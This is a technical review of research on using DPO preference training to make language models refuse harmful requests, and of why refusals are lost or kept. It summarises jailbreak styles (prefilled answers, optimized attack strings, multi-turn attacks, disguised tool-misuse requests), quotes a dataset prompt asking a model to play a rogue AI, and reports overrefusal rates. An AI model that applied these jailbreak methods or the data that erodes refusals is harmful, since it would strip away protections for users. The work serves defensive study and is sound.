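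They tested both methods on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. For the training pairs, the safety-trained model wrote the refusals, and a jailbroken copy, whose safety training had been undone, wrote the harmful answers. The new methods made the models more robust than DPO did against jailbreak attacks, including those that insert the opening of a harmful answer, add a specially optimized string to the prompt, or take place over several turns of conversation. Because the two parts of the loss work together, the attack results alone can't show how much DPO's weakening training signal had limited it.

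Token probabilities are more direct evidence about displacement. After DPO, the tokens of safe responses were less likely than in the original model, even though the pairs contrasted refusals with harmful answers. In the filtered SORRY-Bench runs, the preferred responses also became less likely while refusals increased. Using mixed pairs therefore doesn't guarantee that the preferred refusal becomes more likely.

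Like the other explanations based on the loss function, the gradient argument doesn't explain why some pairs cause much more displacement than others.

### What SafeDPO changes

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem from lost refusals. In datasets labeled for helpfulness, people often prefer an unsafe response because it answers the question better. Ordinary DPO then trains the model to give unsafe answers.

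SafeDPO needs a label that marks each response as safe or unsafe, and it changes the data by three rules:

- If the preferred response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the pair is dropped.

Kim and colleagues prove that training on the changed data has the same optimal solution as a problem in which unsafe responses must have zero probability. The proof is about that optimum, but displacement happens during training, before the model reaches it.

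They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model with about 27,000 SafeRLHF pairs. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmless:

| Training | Harmless answers |
|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 38.6% |
| DPO without pairs whose preferred response was unsafe | 50.5% |
| DPO on safety labels | 76.8% |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% |

The second row shows that removing the misleading pairs was not enough. SafeDPO also turned many of them into correctly labeled mixed pairs, which gave the model direct examples of what to avoid. But SafeDPO also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, the SafeDPO model refused 12.4% of them, while no other method led to a refusal rate above 4%.

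For mixed pairs, SafeDPO also subtracts a constant $\Delta$ inside the sigmoid, making the loss $-\log \sigma(\beta m - \Delta)$. With the published settings of $\beta$ = 0.1 and $\Delta$ = 10, the push stays stronger than DPO's initial push until the margin has grown by 100. This delays the fading that Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe, but it strengthens the push against the unsafe response as much as the push toward the safe one. Kim and colleagues warn that too large a $\Delta$ can make training degenerate, and they found that helpfulness declined at $\Delta$ = 50.

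The constant explains part of SafeDPO's advantage in the table. When Kim and colleagues added it to DPO on safety labels, the share of harmless answers rose from 76.8% to 93.9%. The remaining gap of about three points may come partly from SafeDPO dropping pairs of two unsafe answers, which also lowered refusals in the SORRY-Bench experiment.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues compared DPO and SafeDPO on data in which the safe response was already preferred for every unsafe question. SafeDPO therefore had no pairs to swap, and its constant was the main difference between the two methods. On StrongReject, SafeDPO's share of safe answers was 1.7 to 2.5 points higher than DPO's in all three models. Against GCG, an attack that adds an optimized string to the prompt, it was 2.6 to 18.6 points lower in all three.

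None of these changes targets displacement. SafeDPO keeps pairs of two refusals, and the constant has no effect on them, so their loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. For mixed pairs, the loss still depends only on the margin, so displacement remains possible.

Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, observed this when they trained Gemma-2 on SafeRLHF data. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell markedly under both DPO and SafeDPO. Yet across the eight models they tested, both methods were among the best at preventing harmful answers, although models trained with them also refused more harmless requests and wrote worse answers.

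## Safety training runs in which refusals rose or barely changed

Researchers in four studies from 2025 and 2026 used DPO to train models to refuse harmful requests, and none reported a collapse in refusals like the one on SORRY-Bench. In two of the studies, most models became safer. In a third, refusal rates rose by a few points in some models and fell by a few points in others. In the fourth, the refusal rate stayed at 100%, for reasons that had little to do with safety.

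### Training on attacks that had worked

*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues, 2025) tested how efficiently DPO could protect chat models against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. The experiments used Llama-3.1-Instruct with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 7 and 72 billion. Their developers had already trained all four models with SFT and DPO.

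The Egida dataset has 61,830 prompts, made by rewriting 2,949 dangerous requests from nine public datasets in about 20 attack styles, such as the past tense or a technical report. Each model answered the training prompts, and only those that drew an unsafe answer were kept. That answer became the dispreferred response. The preferred response came from another model, either Mistral-7B or Phi-3-Small, which was given the request without the attack and instructed to answer as safely as possible.

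Every pair contrasted a safe answer with an unsafe one, on a prompt where the model had failed. These are effectively mixed pairs, although some preferred answers were more elaborate than a plain refusal. Each model had between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs. The learning rate was 10⁻⁷ for the two smaller models and 10⁻⁶ for the larger ones. With 8 pairs per update, one pass over the data is roughly 270 to 800 updates for the smaller models.

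Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested the models on topics and attack styles absent from the training data, using a safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to label the answers. The attack success rate fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily with more data.

The group released the trained models with exact figures for the two smaller ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, HPAI-BSC, its account on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists a fall in attack success from 34.7% to 3.8%. Refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts hardly changed, from 32.4% to 31.9% on the harder of two test sets. HPAI-BSC's *Qwen2.5 7B Instruct Egida DPO* lists a smaller fall in attack success, from 47.1% to 32.2%, and a rise in refusals of harmless prompts from 17.5% to 24.0%.

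In their least safe runs, Wang and colleagues also trained the model to prefer another model's response over its own, but they did not check that its own response was unsafe. The success of the Egida runs therefore supports the view that labeling responses by their source caused much of the loss of safety in the earlier experiment. This evidence is only indirect, because the two experiments also used different starting models and learning rates.

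Too much training made some models refuse more harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse many more of them after about 2,000 pairs. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 50,000 examples that included unlabeled data from other sources, refused up to 35% of the harmless prompts in one test set and 70% in the harder one. Qwen-2.5-72B showed no such increase even with 100,000 examples. These rates come from a keyword search, which can mistake a polite opening for a refusal.

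### Requests to misuse file tools

Halloran (2025, *MCP Safety Training*) studied models that can act on a computer through the model context protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Safety-trained models tend to recognize attacks by their suspicious wording. Halloran wrote attacks without such wording, such as a friendly request to look through log files that might contain credentials.

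The attacks came from a public catalog of software vulnerabilities. Halloran used other language models to find 1,150 exploits that would work with a standard set of file tools and to turn each into a casual request. Halloran then set aside 115 for testing. In the training pairs for attacks, the preferred response was always the same refusal message, and the dispreferred one was the series of commands that would carry out the attack. In the pairs for harmless requests, the preferred response used the right tool and the dispreferred one used an opposite tool, such as writing a file instead of reading it. There were 4,410 pairs in total. Training ran for 15 passes, or about 15,000 updates, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and changed only a small set of added parameters.

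Each of the eight models answered every test prompt ten times, and a prompt counted as strictly refused only if the model refused all ten times. This is a much harder test than a single sample, since a model that refused every prompt with probability 0.9 would have a strict refusal rate of only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The measure suits tools that can delete files or open a computer to an intruder, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

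Before training, the average strict refusal rate was 8.5%, and the best model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reached 23.8%. After DPO, the rate rose for most models, and Llama-3.1-8B was still the best at about 34%. Nearly all harmless requests still received help on every sample.

The average gain is unclear. Halloran gives an average relative improvement of 87%, but also an average strict refusal rate of 6.7% after DPO, which is lower than the average before DPO. The second figure can't be right, because Llama-3.2-1B (23.9% after DPO) and Llama-3.1-8B would together bring the average of the eight models above 7% even if the other six never refused.

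DPO raised refusals least in models trained to reason step by step. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the training loss settled well within the 15 passes. Extending the training to 90 passes doubled the strict refusal rate, but that rate had started below 2%.

Halloran also tried adding examples of similar attacks and harmless requests to the prompt. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict refusal rate to 73.4% without any training, and to 79.8% with DPO added. The model could evidently recognize most of these attacks when given examples, but with DPO alone it consistently refused only a minority of them.

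### Small changes in both directions in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, trained five models that can handle Arabic, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had lost many refusals on SORRY-Bench. They ran SFT on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, then DPO on 10,000 pairs for harmful prompts and 10,000 for benign ones. They used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and batches of 32, so one pass took 625 updates.

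The harmful prompts were Arabic translations of prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and each was paired with a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. The two versions of DPO differed only in the benign pairs, where the preferred answer was always helpful. The rejected answer was also helpful in version 1 but was a needless refusal in version 2.

The test used 1,254 harmful and 10,823 benign prompts that people had written in Arabic. Each cell of the table gives the refusal rate on harmful prompts, followed by the rate on benign ones.

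| Model | Untuned | After SFT | After DPO, version 1 | After DPO, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 86.2% / 19.4% | 92.3% / 16.5% | 88.0% / 17.3% | 88.1% / 16.3% |
| Fanar-1-9B | 74.7% / 28.8% | 90.0% / 14.0% | 97.2% / 30.1% | not measured |
| Llama-3-8B | 79.6% / 10.6% | 92.8% / 22.0% | 94.5% / 28.3% | 96.2% / 31.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 71.1% / 9.5% | 92.8% / 22.6% | 85.7% / 17.8% | 86.1% / 17.9% |
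| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.9% / 8.3% | 92.4% / 18.6% | 90.3% / 14.7% | 89.4% / 13.8% |

DPO lowered refusals of harmful prompts by 2 to 7 points in ALLaM and both Qwen models, and raised them by 2 to 7 points in Llama and Fanar. Even where refusals fell, the models in the table refused more harmful prompts than they had before SFT.

The drops are small but probably real. The researchers arranged the training files in different orders, and the table uses the runs in which harmful and benign pairs alternated. The training software reshuffled the data anyway, so the other runs serve as rough repeats. In all of those runs, ALLaM and the Qwen models ended up refusing fewer harmful prompts than they had after SFT.

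One Llama run produced a model that refused far too many benign prompts. With version 1 and the harmful pairs listed first, it refused 74.8% of them and 89.3% of harmful prompts. The other two Llama runs with version 1 refused less than 30% of benign prompts, so the same recipe can produce very different models.

Some models refused less after training, and their refusals fell by about as much with version 1 as with version 2. Only version 2 included pairs that trained the models to avoid needless refusals, so these pairs can't be the main cause of the drop. In the Qwen models, refusals of harmful and benign prompts fell together, and in Llama and Fanar they rose together. DPO seems to have changed how readily these models refused in general more than how well they told harmful prompts from benign ones.

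A response that doesn't refuse a harmful prompt can still be harmless. Two people checked a sample of 300 responses, including 44 that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. Of these, 25 gave harmful help, and the others were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections. If that proportion held generally, ALLaM's 4-point drop in refusals would mean 2 or 3 more harmful answers per 100 harmful prompts.

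### A refusal rate of 100% in Hausa

In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. They machine-translated 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with a preferred and a dispreferred response, and had people correct 3,000 of the translations. They ran SFT followed by DPO, once on the corrected examples alone and once on all 10,000. They don't state the learning rate.

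The model's refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts was 100% before any training, after SFT and after DPO. DPO also appeared to fix a side effect of SFT, which had made the model refuse too many of the 200 benign prompts:

| Version of the model | Refusal rate, harmful prompts | Refusal rate, benign prompts | Quality score, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 9.6% | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 100% | 40.5% | 0.238 |
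| SFT and DPO, 3,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 100% | 24.5% | 0.350 |
| SFT and DPO, 10,000 examples | 100% | 11.0% | 0.036 |

The quality score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how clear and natural the Hausa is. After DPO, the judge rated 94% to 95% of the responses to harmful prompts as low quality.

The 100% figures are misleading because the judge only labeled each answer safe or unsafe. An incoherent answer contains no usable instructions, so it was labeled safe and counted toward the refusal rate. Lemofouet and colleagues recognize this problem in the untuned model, whose apparent safety they attribute to its weak Hausa. The same problem affects the DPO models. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, both rambled about the shop and never refused.

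The run on 10,000 examples could have been an informative test of same-type pairs. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, 7,000 of the 10,000 examples were uncorrected pairs, each containing two safe responses of different quality. One might expect training on these pairs to weaken refusals, but it is hard to tell whether it did, because the measure gave the untuned model a perfect score for incoherent text.

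Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the loss of fluency to the DPO objective, which rewards a difference between two responses rather than the quality of either. That is plausible, but the DPO models are suspiciously similar to the untuned model. They score about the same on every measure, some of their answers repeat the untuned model's wording almost exactly, and all three answered one Hausa question mostly in Chinese. Further training of the SFT model would probably not reproduce these details. A simpler explanation is that the SFT weights were not loaded when DPO began, in which case the DPO stage changed very little. The published results are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

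### The runs side by side

The table compares these runs with the SORRY-Bench experiment. The first figure in each result is the rate just before DPO, so for the Arabic and Hausa runs it is the rate after SFT.

| Study | Starting model | Pairs for harmful prompts | All pairs | Learning rate | New SFT stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Gemma-2B-IT | mostly same-type | about 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | no | refusals 80.5% → 54.8% |
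| Razin and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | mostly same-type | about 370 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | no | refusals 74.4% → 33.4% |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | mixed | 2,153–6,410 | 10⁻⁷ | no | attack success 34.7% → 3.8% |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | mixed | 2,153–6,410 | 10⁻⁷ | no | attack success 47.1% → 32.2% |
| Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B | mixed | 2,153–6,410 | 10⁻⁶ | no | attack success fell 10–30 points |
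| Halloran | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | mixed | 4,410 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | no | strict refusals 23.8% → about 34% |
| Halloran | seven others | mixed | 4,410 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | no | strict refusals rose in most |
| Zbib and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Fanar | mixed | 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | yes | refusals rose 2–7 points |
| Zbib and colleagues | ALLaM, Qwen-2.5-3B and 7B | mixed | 20,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | yes | refusals fell 2–7 points |
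| Lemofouet and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | mixed | 3,000 | not stated | yes | "refusals" 100% → 100% |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 30% mixed, 70% two safe answers | 10,000 | not stated | yes | "refusals" 100% → 100% |

The results use different measures, so only the direction of each change is comparable, not its size. Attack success counts unsafe answers to disguised requests, strict refusal requires ten refusals out of ten, and the Arabic and SORRY-Bench rates each use one answer per prompt.

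### Which differences could explain the results

Compared with the successful runs, the SORRY-Bench runs used mostly same-type pairs, a learning rate 5 to 50 times higher, far fewer pairs, and preferred responses written by the model itself. In the other studies, the preferred responses came from other models, existing datasets or a fixed text. Because these differences occur together, it is unclear from the successful runs which of them protected refusals.

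Two of the candidates look less important. A new SFT stage isn't necessary, since the Egida and tool-use runs didn't have one. A large dataset isn't necessary either, at least to avoid a loss of refusals, because about 370 gold pairs were enough on SORRY-Bench.

Benign pairs aren't needed to protect refusals, and they may weaken the training. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced part of their safety data with general preference pairs, in proportions from 25% to 100%, and every mixture left the model less safe than safety pairs alone. The benign pairs, which made up half the data for the Arabic models, could have contributed to the lower refusal rates in some of them, but they can't be the whole explanation because the same data raised refusals in Llama and Fanar.

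Whether training succeeded doesn't depend in any simple way on the starting model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost refusals in some runs and gained them in others, though its refusal rates before any new training were similar on SORRY-Bench and the Arabic test. The five Arabic models all began DPO with refusal rates between 90% and 93%, but the rates rose for some and fell for others.

Strong alignment in the starting model matters more for the data the model produces, because ordinary sampling yields few pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues solved this by attacking the model first, which gave them thousands of its own unsafe answers to use as dispreferred responses. A developer whose model refuses nearly every plain harmful request could do the same.

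The most likely causes are therefore the type of pair, the source of the preferred response and the learning rate, alone or in combination. Mixed pairs don't guarantee more refusals, as the three Arabic models show, but those models' losses were much smaller than the losses on SORRY-Bench.

The effect of the learning rate is harder to judge, because the runs with lower learning rates also made many more updates. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of updates gives a rough idea of how far training could move each parameter. This product is about 0.0003 for the Arabic runs (625 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁷) and 0.00006 for the SORRY-Bench runs (12 updates at 5 × 10⁻⁶). The comparison ignores differences between the optimizers and changes in the learning rate during training. Still, less training doesn't explain why the Arabic models kept their refusals.

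The Egida data would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could keep the prompts and settings but pair a safe answer from Mistral with a safe answer from Phi, so that both responses come from other models. If attack success then rose, the type of pair would matter even at a low learning rate. If it did not rise, the learning rate or the source of the responses would be the more likely explanation.

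The published successes are also weak evidence of how often safety DPO backfires in practice. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ran 270 DPO trainings, and the models they released came out of that search. A developer's first attempt has not been selected in this way, and researchers may be less likely to write up a recipe that failed.

### The missing log probabilities

None of the four studies reports the log probabilities of the preferred responses before and after DPO, so we don't know whether these runs avoided likelihood displacement or went through a benign form of it. Benign displacement is a real possibility, as the filtered SORRY-Bench runs showed.

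The training data give some reason to expect results to differ between studies. Halloran used one refusal message for every attack, so every pair trained the model toward that message and away from a different set of commands. The message probably became more likely. In the Egida runs, other models wrote the preferred answers, which were probably unlikely at the start of training, so their likelihood had plenty of room to rise, as it did for the gold pairs.

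The Hausa results might instead show displacement. If DPO started from the SFT model, it replaced some of the fluent refusals that SFT had taught with garbled text. The study's safety scores could not detect this change because the judge counted garbled text as safe.

Anyone with enough computing power could check how training on Egida changed the likelihood of the preferred answers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues have released all four trained models and the training pairs, so the only remaining step is to compute the log probability of each preferred answer under each trained model and its original.

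## Refusals lost in general-purpose preference training

Developers usually run DPO on a large mixture of chat, math, coding and safety prompts, mainly to make the model more useful, and rarely on refusal data alone. A fall in refusals after this training is a different case from the SORRY-Bench experiment, because most of the preference pairs have nothing to do with refusing and some may reward complying instead.

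### Safety scores before and after DPO

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes test scores for its open models after each stage of training. Its reports *Tulu 3* (2024) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe the same sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning mainly uses tasks such as math, where a program can check the answer. The table gives the models' combined safety scores, where higher is safer. The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

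| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tulu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

DPO lowered the score in four of the six models, by 2.2 to 5.9 points. These drops are far smaller than the 26- and 41-point drops in refusals on SORRY-Bench, but they matter in models that start near the top of the scale. For Tulu 3 8B, the shortfall from a perfect score nearly doubled, from 6.9 to 12.8 points. DPO also raised this model's score from 12.4 to 33.5 on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers to another model's.

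Safety scores also fell in three of the six models during the last stage, which used no preference pairs. Olmo 3 7B Instruct's score did not fall during DPO but dropped 2.3 points afterward.

### What the developers disclose about safety pairs

Both reports list the prompts available for DPO. Datasets on safety and noncompliance supplied 63,695 of the 425,145 prompts for Tulu 3 (15%) and 11,881 of the 200,000 for the Olmo 3 Think models (6%).

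For Tulu 3, Ai2 collected responses from its own SFT model and other models, then labeled them through pairwise comparisons. For the Think models, it simply preferred Qwen 3 32B's response over that of the much weaker Qwen 3 0.6B, whatever the two responses contained. On a harmful prompt, this rule favors refusal if only the larger model refuses, and compliance if only the smaller model refuses.

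The Think model's safety score still rose during DPO, so labeling by source doesn't always reduce safety, although it did badly in Wang and colleagues' experiments. Their worst datasets used the trained model's own responses as the dispreferred ones. Ai2 took its dispreferred responses from a third model, which may have done less damage.

Prompt counts don't show how many of the safety pairs were mixed, how many contained two refusals, and how many rewarded compliance. A developer would need those numbers to tell why a safety score fell.

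### Equal refusal rates, unequal losses

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, tested whether models that refuse equally often before DPO also lose refusals equally. They made several copies of an OLMo-2-1B model pretrained on about 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of those drafts.

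All copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. DPO used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and a $\beta$ of 0.1. Before DPO, the web copy refused 89.5% of harmful prompts and the safety copy 88.2%, averaged over three benchmarks. DPO lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points for the web copy and 24.0 points for the safety copy, to about 57% and 64%.

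Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other training after SFT:

| Training after SFT | Refusals lost, web copy | Refusals lost, safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| DPO, user votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.1 points | 6.8 points |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

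The order of the pretraining text also affected how far the refusal rate fell during DPO. Of two copies trained on the same web and safety text, the one trained on the safety text last lost about 21 points, and the one trained on it first lost about 36. The refusal rate before DPO is therefore a poor predictor of how much of it will remain afterward.

The arithmetic runs are the most informative about displacement. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group average. This training has no preferred responses whose probability could fall, so likelihood displacement in the sense used for DPO can't explain the lost refusals. Lu and colleagues treat them as a side effect of training that never rewarded refusing, but don't identify a mechanism.

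Displacement could still have contributed to the loss of refusals in the DPO runs. The researchers measured how far log probabilities moved on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, but only as an absolute distance, so the measurement doesn't show whether preferred responses became less likely. It is also unclear how many UltraFeedback pairs favored compliance with a harmful request.

Finished models probably lose less refusal behavior than the early copies did. When Lu and colleagues started from a checkpoint pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens, the web copy still refused an average of 85% of harmful prompts after DPO, so it can't have lost more than 15 points. The safety text no longer gave an advantage at that checkpoint, perhaps because 500 million tokens are a tiny fraction of such a long pretraining run. A lower learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ also reduced the losses in both early copies.

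### Pairs that reward compliance

Some preference datasets directly train a model to answer harmful requests. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, looked for this effect in Dolci, the preference data behind Olmo 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They compared how often each group of related features was active in preferred and dispreferred responses. The differences predicted well which features would become more common in the model's answers after DPO ($R^2$ = 0.9).

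The search turned up pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. In one example from *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same work by the interpretability company Goodfire, the prompt asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find a drug dealer. The preferred response complies, and the dispreferred one refuses.

Bhalla and colleagues then compared four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, before and after DPO. The largest Llama model was trained on Tulu 3 data and the other three on Dolci. DPO made the models refuse fewer harmful requests, but also fewer benign requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In a September account of the work, Ai2 (2026) acknowledged that preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with harmful requests, and attributed part of the change to Dolci pairs that favored compliance.

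This finding appears to conflict with the stage scores, in which Olmo 3 7B Instruct gained 0.4 points during DPO. However, the two evaluations used different sets of tests, and a combined score can stay level while one kind of refusal declines.

#### What reward shaping changed

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to keep the models from learning compliance, including removing pairs and altering the model's internal activity during training. The most consistent was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted behavior from the reward. If $s(y)$ measures how strongly a response complies with a harmful request and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction, the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO gives this loss for one pair:

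$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \lambda\,[s(y^+) - s(y^-)]\big)$$

Here $m$ is again the growth of the margin. Suppose the added term is 2 when the preferred response complies and the other refuses. The initial weight of the push then drops from 0.5 to 0.12, because the score already accounts for most of the preference. If the refusal is preferred instead, the term is −2 and the weight rises to 0.88. In this case, the term works like the constant in SafeDPO.

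Reward shaping raised refusals of harmful requests in most of the models while keeping much of the gain in general ability from DPO. Unlike removing pairs, which can only take a signal away, reward shaping could also raise refusals above their level before DPO, because a larger $\lambda$ strengthens the refusal signal beyond what the data contain.

When both responses in a pair are refusals, their compliance scores are about equal, so the added term is close to zero and the loss is almost the same as in ordinary DPO. Reward shaping still worked, which suggests that such pairs were not the main problem in Dolci. This evidence is indirect because a stronger push from the mixed pairs could have masked some harm from the refusal-only pairs.

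#### Mislabeled pairs in the OLMo 2 data

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found many pairs in the OLMo 2 preference data that appear to be mislabeled, with compliance preferred over refusal. Swapping the labels on the 30,000 flagged pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful compliance by 78% on requests that combined a harmful task with a formatting instruction.

Swapping the labels removes training toward compliance and adds training toward refusal. Both changes should lower the rate, so the mislabeled pairs did not necessarily cause 78% of the problem.

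### A general preference for helpful answers

A model can also learn to refuse less without seeing any pair that rewards harmful compliance. If the preferred answers to ordinary questions are consistently fuller and more compliant than the rejected ones, the model may become more compliant on all requests, including harmful ones.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (2026), found signs of such a broad shift. They tracked Olmo 3 7B Instruct through training using 43,960 questions, each of which forced an implicit choice between two values. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. They could partly predict the changes from the DPO data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes.

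*Where do LLM values come from*, the longer version of the study, reports similar predictions from a random-looking 1% of the data, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over many pairs. The pair that most encouraged one harmful behavior favored compliance, but the same dataset contained pairs that favored refusal, and these did not prevent the behavior. The study notes that this is hard to explain by a few bad examples. One possible explanation it gives is that the model learned a general trait, "be helpful, don't refuse".

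*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that removing 60,000 flagged pairs from the preference data did not reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. The paper concludes that the behavior was spread throughout the data. Refusals could be lost in the same way, and if so, filtering the data for harmful prompts would not restore them.

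### Telling the three causes apart

Displacement from refusal pairs, pairs that reward compliance and a general preference for helpful answers all produce the same falling refusal rate. They differ in which changes to the data should prevent the fall:

| Cause | Change that should keep refusals high | Further sign |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from refusal pairs | Removing pairs of two refusals | Refusals labeled as preferred lose probability, and harmful answers to the same prompts gain it |
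| Pairs that reward compliance | Removing those pairs or swapping their labels | The loss is greatest on requests that resemble those pairs |
| General preference for helpful answers | Changing the general data or adding refusal training | Refusals fall even when the data contain no harmful prompts |

The signs in the last column are weaker evidence than the retraining runs. A general shift toward helpfulness would also make preferred refusals less likely, so a drop in their log probabilities can't identify displacement on its own. A fall in needless refusals alongside justified ones doesn't help much either, because it happened both with Dolci, which contains pairs that reward compliance, and in the two Qwen models that Zbib and colleagues trained on Arabic data, where every pair for a harmful prompt preferred a refusal.

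As with the filtering on SORRY-Bench, a fair test needs a control in which the developer removes the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The causes may act together, so it would help to remove each of the two kinds of suspect pairs separately and then both together. If refusals still fell with both kinds removed, the general data would be the likely source.

For the Dolci and OLMo 2 data, the evidence is strongest for pairs that reward compliance as a cause of lost refusals, since changing their influence changed the outcome. The evidence for a general preference is weaker, although some broad effect of this kind seems necessary to explain why refusals also fell after training on arithmetic. That training rewarded correct answers rather than helpful ones, so the model may lose refusals when nothing in further training maintains them.

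No published study has shown that displacement lowered refusals in a full pipeline, but the effect is plausible wherever the safety data include many pairs in which both responses are refusals. Dolci is public, so anyone able to repeat the DPO stage could test this by labeling the responses to its safety prompts, removing those pairs and checking whether the model keeps more of its refusals.

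## What training records and refusal tests can miss

Standard DPO software logs the loss, the margin, the reward accuracy and usually the log probabilities of both responses. It computes these on responses already in the dataset, so the curves can look healthy before anyone has read an answer from the trained model. Researchers often treat the curves as evidence of quality. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects 30,000 pairs for safety training, concludes from a falling loss and a smoothly rising margin that the pairs provide a "well-conditioned preference signal". The loss also fell when Razin and colleagues trained Llama on SORRY-Bench, but the model's refusal rate dropped by more than half.

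### What each record measures

A falling loss shows that margins have grown overall, but not which response's probability changed. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives examples of model pairs in which the model with the lower DPO loss also has the lower win rate.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) saw the same thing in a real run, reported in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and had a GPT-4 judge rate 500 of its answers at each stage. The win rate rose at first and then declined, while the loss on held-out preference pairs kept falling, so tracking that loss would not have revealed the problem. The judge compared general quality, so the run doesn't show what happened to refusals.

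The logged margin is usually $\beta$ times the growth in the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. A logged value of 1 means that the gap has grown by 10 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2 if $\beta$ is 0.5. The margin has no upper limit, so no value counts as perfect, and a few pairs with very large growth can raise the average.

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs whose margin has grown at all, so a tiny change in the right direction is enough. Chen and colleagues contrast it with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response is now more probable than the dispreferred one. If the dispreferred response starts with a log probability higher by $c$, they prove that the ranking becomes correct only when the loss on that pair reaches

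$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With $c$ = 20 and $\beta$ = 0.1, the loss is 0.127. A pair counts as correct in reward accuracy once its loss drops below the starting value of 0.693. In the Pythia run, fewer than 10% of the wrong rankings had been corrected when validation loss was lowest.

Even if a model correctly ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, that is weak evidence that it will refuse. Any particular long text is improbable, so a model that nearly always complies may still give one short refusal a higher probability than one specific 400-token harmful answer.

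Reward accuracy is also a poor way to choose between models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared five versions of safety DPO, and their accuracies on held-out pairs were within about three points of each other. On Llama-3-8B, for example, standard DPO scored 88.9% and Curri-DPO 90.6%. The versions differed much more on adversarial and unfamiliar prompts.

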